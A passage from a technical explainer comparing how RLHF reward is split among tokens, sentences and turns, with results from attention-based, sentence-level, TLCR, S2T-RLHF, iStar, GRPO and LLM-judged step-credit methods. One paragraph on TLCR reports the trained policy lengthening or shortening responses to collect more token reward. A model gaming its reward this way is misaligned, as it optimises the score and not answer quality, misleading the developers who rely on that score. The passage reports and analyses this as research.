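A smaller unit gives the policy more scores, but the labels constrain each score less. Suppose a turn has 100 tokens, and each token's score has an independent error of about 0.1. If every token contributes 0.01, the error in a token's score is ten times its true value. The turn's true total is 1 and its error is about √100 × 0.1 = 1, so its relative error is a tenth as large. If one token instead contributes the whole 1, that token's true score is ten times its error. The turn's total is no more reliable than before, and using it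 also rewards the 99 tokens that made no difference. When training fits only the sum, errors within a response also tend to cancel, which further favours the larger unit.

### Four ways to score the parts

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides an ordinary reward model's score among the response's tokens. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* fits sentence scores to preferences between responses. *TLCR* (2024) trains a separate network to judge tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a response's score among its sentences, then each sentence's share among its tokens.

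| Method | Score of each part | Do the parts sum to the response's score? | Result against a reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (Chan and colleagues) | Attention weight × response score | Yes | Preferred in 69% of dialogue comparisons |
| Sentence scores | Learned weight × change in prefix score | Yes, because their sum defines the response's score | 58.5% win rate, or 51.4% corrected for length |
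| *TLCR* | 2p − 1, where p is the predicted probability that the token is good | No | 5.04 against 4.68 on MT-Bench, which is scored from 1 to 10 |
| Sentences, then tokens (Chen and colleagues) | Sentence share × token share × response score | Yes, before adjustments in training | 53.0% wins, 36.5% losses |

The experiments used different models and judges, so the rows don't rank the methods.

### Dividing a score by attention

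Chan and colleagues divide a reward model's score for a response among the response's tokens, using the model's attention weights, which set how much each token feeds into the score. They average the weights in the last layer and rescale them to sum to 1 over the response. If a response scores 4 and its three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the tokens' rewards are 0.4, 2.4 and 1.2. The reward model still scores only complete responses, so the unit it is queried on doesn't change.

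The researchers also tried dividing the score evenly among the tokens, which uses no information about which ones were good. The table shows the average reward during training.

| Task | Reward at the end | Divided evenly | Divided by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

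On dialogue, dividing the reward evenly achieved 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, so most of the benefit came from giving the policy some reward earlier. Attention mattered much more for the film reviews, but the policy there was GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The differences on summaries are within the margin of error.

When the researchers lengthened the reviews, up to 140–160 tokens, runs with a reward only at the end became unstable and often got worse after reaching a good policy. Runs with any of the divided rewards, including the evenly divided one, stayed stable. The researchers did little tuning, so other settings might have prevented the instability.

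Chan and colleagues argue that dividing a response's score among its tokens by attention is a form of potential shaping and so can't change which policy is best. Their proof treats the finished response as already determined by the prefix, but during training the policy samples the rest. Suppose an opening can end with word A or word B. With A, the response scores 4 and the last word has 10% of the attention, so A's reward is 0.4. With B, the response scores 2 and the last word has 50%, so B's reward is 1. An algorithm that credits each token only with the rewards from that token onwards will favour B, even though A makes the better response and the token rewards still add up to each response's score.

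Attention weights also can't be negative, so a word that spoils a good response still gets a positive reward. *SCAR* (2025) raises this objection and instead uses Shapley values, which measure how much the score changes on average when a part is added to different combinations of the other parts. These values can be negative, and *SCAR* reports higher final rewards with them than with either attention weights or a single reward at the end. However, computing them requires scoring text with parts missing, which reintroduces the mismatch that attention weights avoid.

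### Sentence scores and the cost of the wrong query

The sentence-level model multiplies each sentence's change in prefix score by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to these sums. With equal weights, the intermediate scores would cancel and leave an ordinary response-level model, so the intermediate prefixes affect the loss only because the weights differ.

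This model was 2.7% more accurate than a response-level one on RewardBench, which tests how well models rank responses. Its developers then used its sentence scores to train a 3-billion-parameter policy and compared that policy with others trained in different ways.

| Comparison policy | Win rate of sentence training | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 79.1% | 62.0% |
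| Response-level model, read at the end | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Response-level model, read at each sentence | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| Sentence-level model, read at the end | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Token-level model | 53.4% | 62.8% |

The second and third rows show that querying a response-level model on the unfinished text after every sentence, instead of at the end of the response, lost most of the policy's gains. In theory, rewarding unweighted changes in score is only reward shaping and doesn't change which response is best. The loss therefore probably came from prefix scores that were noisy enough to disrupt training.

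The fourth row keeps the same sentence-level model and changes only when the policy receives the reward. Giving the policy each sentence's score separately helped slightly. The advantage over the response-level model nearly disappears after correcting for length, so it is weak evidence that the answers are better.

### Judging tokens directly

*TLCR* gets token labels from GPT-4, which edits a rejected response as little as possible to make it more like the preferred one. Tokens that GPT-4 adds count as good, tokens it removes count as bad, and the rest are neutral. The network trains on tokens and scores tokens, so its training and query units match.

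The labels also contain information that ordinary preferences lack, which may explain part of the gain. In a check for this, a response-level model trained on pairs of original and edited responses produced a policy that scored only 4.21 on MT-Bench. The edits alone therefore weren't enough to produce the gain, although a response-level model may learn poorly from pairs that differ by only a few words.

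Because the token rewards don't have to sum to a response's score, the policy can increase its total reward by changing the length of its responses. Without the negative rewards, the policy wrote longer responses to collect more positive rewards, and without the positive rewards, it wrote shorter ones. The version with both kinds of reward outperformed a reward given at the end of the response, but the evidence comes from one model with 7 billion parameters and one preference dataset. The network's 81.4% accuracy on token labels measures agreement with GPT-4's edits, not with people.

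### Sentences first, then tokens

S2T-RLHF replaces each sentence in turn with alternative versions and records how the score of the whole response changes. It uses these changes to estimate how much each sentence matters, and a formula from bargaining theory turns the estimates into positive shares. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. As with attention weights, the reward model scores only complete responses, and every part has the same sign as the total. In practice, the shares rescale PPO's advantages, with a limit on extreme values, so the parts add up exactly to the total only in theory.

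Chen and colleagues argue that sentences are a more stable unit than tokens. Their tests support this for early training, when the token-only version was more likely to become unstable at high learning rates. The tests don't settle which unit gives better responses, because the result depended on the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method, which combines both units, beat the sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4% and the token-only version by 48.6% to 41.6%, so tokens looked better than sentences. With a separate reward model as the judge, the margins were 49.5% to 44.6% and 52.2% to 43.5%, so sentences looked better. The full method won all four comparisons, but every policy was the same 9-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF.

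### Turns and tokens in long tasks

In agent tasks and conversations, the turn is a natural unit between the token and the whole episode. The clearest comparisons of token-level and turn-level rewards use implicit rewards, because the same reward model can then give each token either its own score or the total for its turn.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced iStar, which trains an implicit reward model on pairs of better and worse episodes while the policy learns. The paper tested iStar on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested turn rewards in conversations with a simulated user. The table shows results with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average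 of other attempts at the same task.

| Task | Outcome only | With turn scores | With token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, success | 76.6% | 89.1% | 82.0% |
| VisualSokoban, success | 85.9% | 93.0% | 89.1% |
| Mathematics tutoring, accuracy | 29.1% | 29.1% | 29.8% |
| Document writing, BLEU | 37.4 | 44.6 | 41.0 |
| Medical consultation, diagnosis score | 65.1 | 68.4 | 61.4 |

Token scores beat the outcome alone on four of the five tasks, so they carried useful information. Turn scores beat token scores on every task except tutoring. With GRPO, a similar algorithm, token scores again did better on tutoring (30.2% against 26.4%) and much worse on medical consultation (56.4 against 67.6). One wrong number can make a mathematical answer wrong, which might favour a finer unit on tutoring, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

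The first two rows come from single training runs. Over three runs on WebShop, success averaged 77.4% with the outcome reward alone and 86.5% with iStar, so that gain is fairly secure. How the scores were combined also mattered about as much as the unit. iStar computes separate advantages for the episode and the turn, then adds them. When Liu and colleagues instead added the turn scores to the outcome reward before computing advantages, success on WebShop was 81.3%.

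Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of turns settled early in training, while the ranking of tokens took much longer. A settled ranking can still be wrong, so their check against human judgement is more informative. Experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations, and the turn scores agreed with 47 of the 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. They had no equivalent check for tokens.

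Another version of their method turns the scores into shares of the true outcome:

reward for turn k = outcome × e^(s_k / η) / (sum of e^(s_j / η) over all turns j).

Here s_k is the turn's implicit score, and a small η concentrates the reward on the highest-scoring turn. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, an outcome of 0.9 and η = 1, the turns receive 0.60, 0.22 and 0.08. This scaling raised the RLOO results to 32.5%, 44.8 and 69.2 on the three conversation tasks. Giving turns random shares of the outcome did about as well as leaving it undivided, so the gain here came from the learned scores and not just from spreading the reward. But no token version used the same scaling, so the additional gain isn't evidence that turns are a better unit than tokens.

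The policies in the main conversation tests had only 3 billion parameters. In both studies, the finer rewards also required training a second language model, so the comparisons used the same task and policy but different amounts of compute.

### What outcomes can teach without a reward model

GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response. If a program checks the answers, GRPO needs no reward model.

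*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* proves that this update already contains some step credit. Suppose six responses have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. The tokens in that opening receive three updates, which together act as if each copy had the average reward of those three responses, 0.33. This is below the group average of 0.42, so the opening gets an advantage of −0.22 and training makes it less likely.

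The equivalence redescribes the same update and adds no information. It holds only with a particular form of the loss and one update per batch. In one experiment, all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses included some with a shared prefix, but a common opening phrase is enough to count as one. After two responses diverge for good, each token again gets credit only from its own response's outcome.

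The paper treats the example as a flaw because training discourages the opening of the best response three times. Its remedy divides the update by the number of responses that share the opening. But the opening does lead to below-average results under the current policy, so discouraging it is wrong only if the policy could learn to finish it well. On five mathematics benchmarks, the remedy raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 48.4% to 55.8% in one setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% in another. A 1-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points in one setting and lost 0.2 in the other.

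Outcome-only training has a clearer weakness when every attempt in a group fails, because all the advantages are zero even if some attempts came much closer than others.

### Asking a general model about each step

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, fill this gap without training a reward model. They give an existing model the log of a finished episode and ask whether each step made progress. The model returns a probability p for each step, and the step's credit is

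(p − average p in the group) / (standard deviation of p in the group).

They add this credit to the advantage from GRPO. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and on 14 of 16 WebShop tasks. The step credit still separated useful actions from pointless ones. After training, the success rate was 90.0% in familiar ALFWorld rooms, compared with 66.3% for GRPO alone, and 72.2% on WebShop, compared with 59.1%. The gains were smaller for methods that already had some step credit.

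Fan and colleagues had to change the formula for WebShop. An untrained agent often selects the wrong options and buys the wrong product, so these actions get low scores while searching gets high ones. Comparing all steps with one average would teach the agent to browse and avoid buying, though it can't succeed without a purchase. They instead compare each step with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with other purchases, and use the outcome reward to teach the agent which kind of action to take.

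The title overstates the evidence. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the tests covered two simulated environments. The researchers wrote a separate question for each environment, and the ALFWorld question lists what counts as progress. The model that answers these questions is given the episode's outcome, so it explains a known result instead of predicting one. Each step is credited only for its own score, not for what follows, so this credit isn't potential-based shaping and can change which policy is best.

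### When does each unit fit?

Longer tasks strengthen the case for dividing the reward, but length alone is not a reason to score individual tokens. Dividing the reward evenly stabilised training on the long film reviews without identifying which tokens were good. A developer who only needs more stable training can therefore try even division before adding a second model.

The reliability of the outcome score matters more than the size of the unit. If a program can check the result and the policy succeeds fairly often, training on outcomes alone avoids the errors of a learned scorer. If success is rare, rewarding individual steps can provide a signal before the first success. If the outcome score comes from a fallible reward model, dividing that score among smaller units can't correct its errors.

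The unit should also be small enough that its parts deserve similar credit. A turn is too large when the policy reasons well and then clicks the wrong button, because one score must cover both. Scoring the reasoning and the action separately would fix this without scoring every token. Turns also have an advantage over steps whose boundaries the policy marks itself. A turn ends when the user or the environment responds, so the policy can't merge two turns by leaving out a line break.
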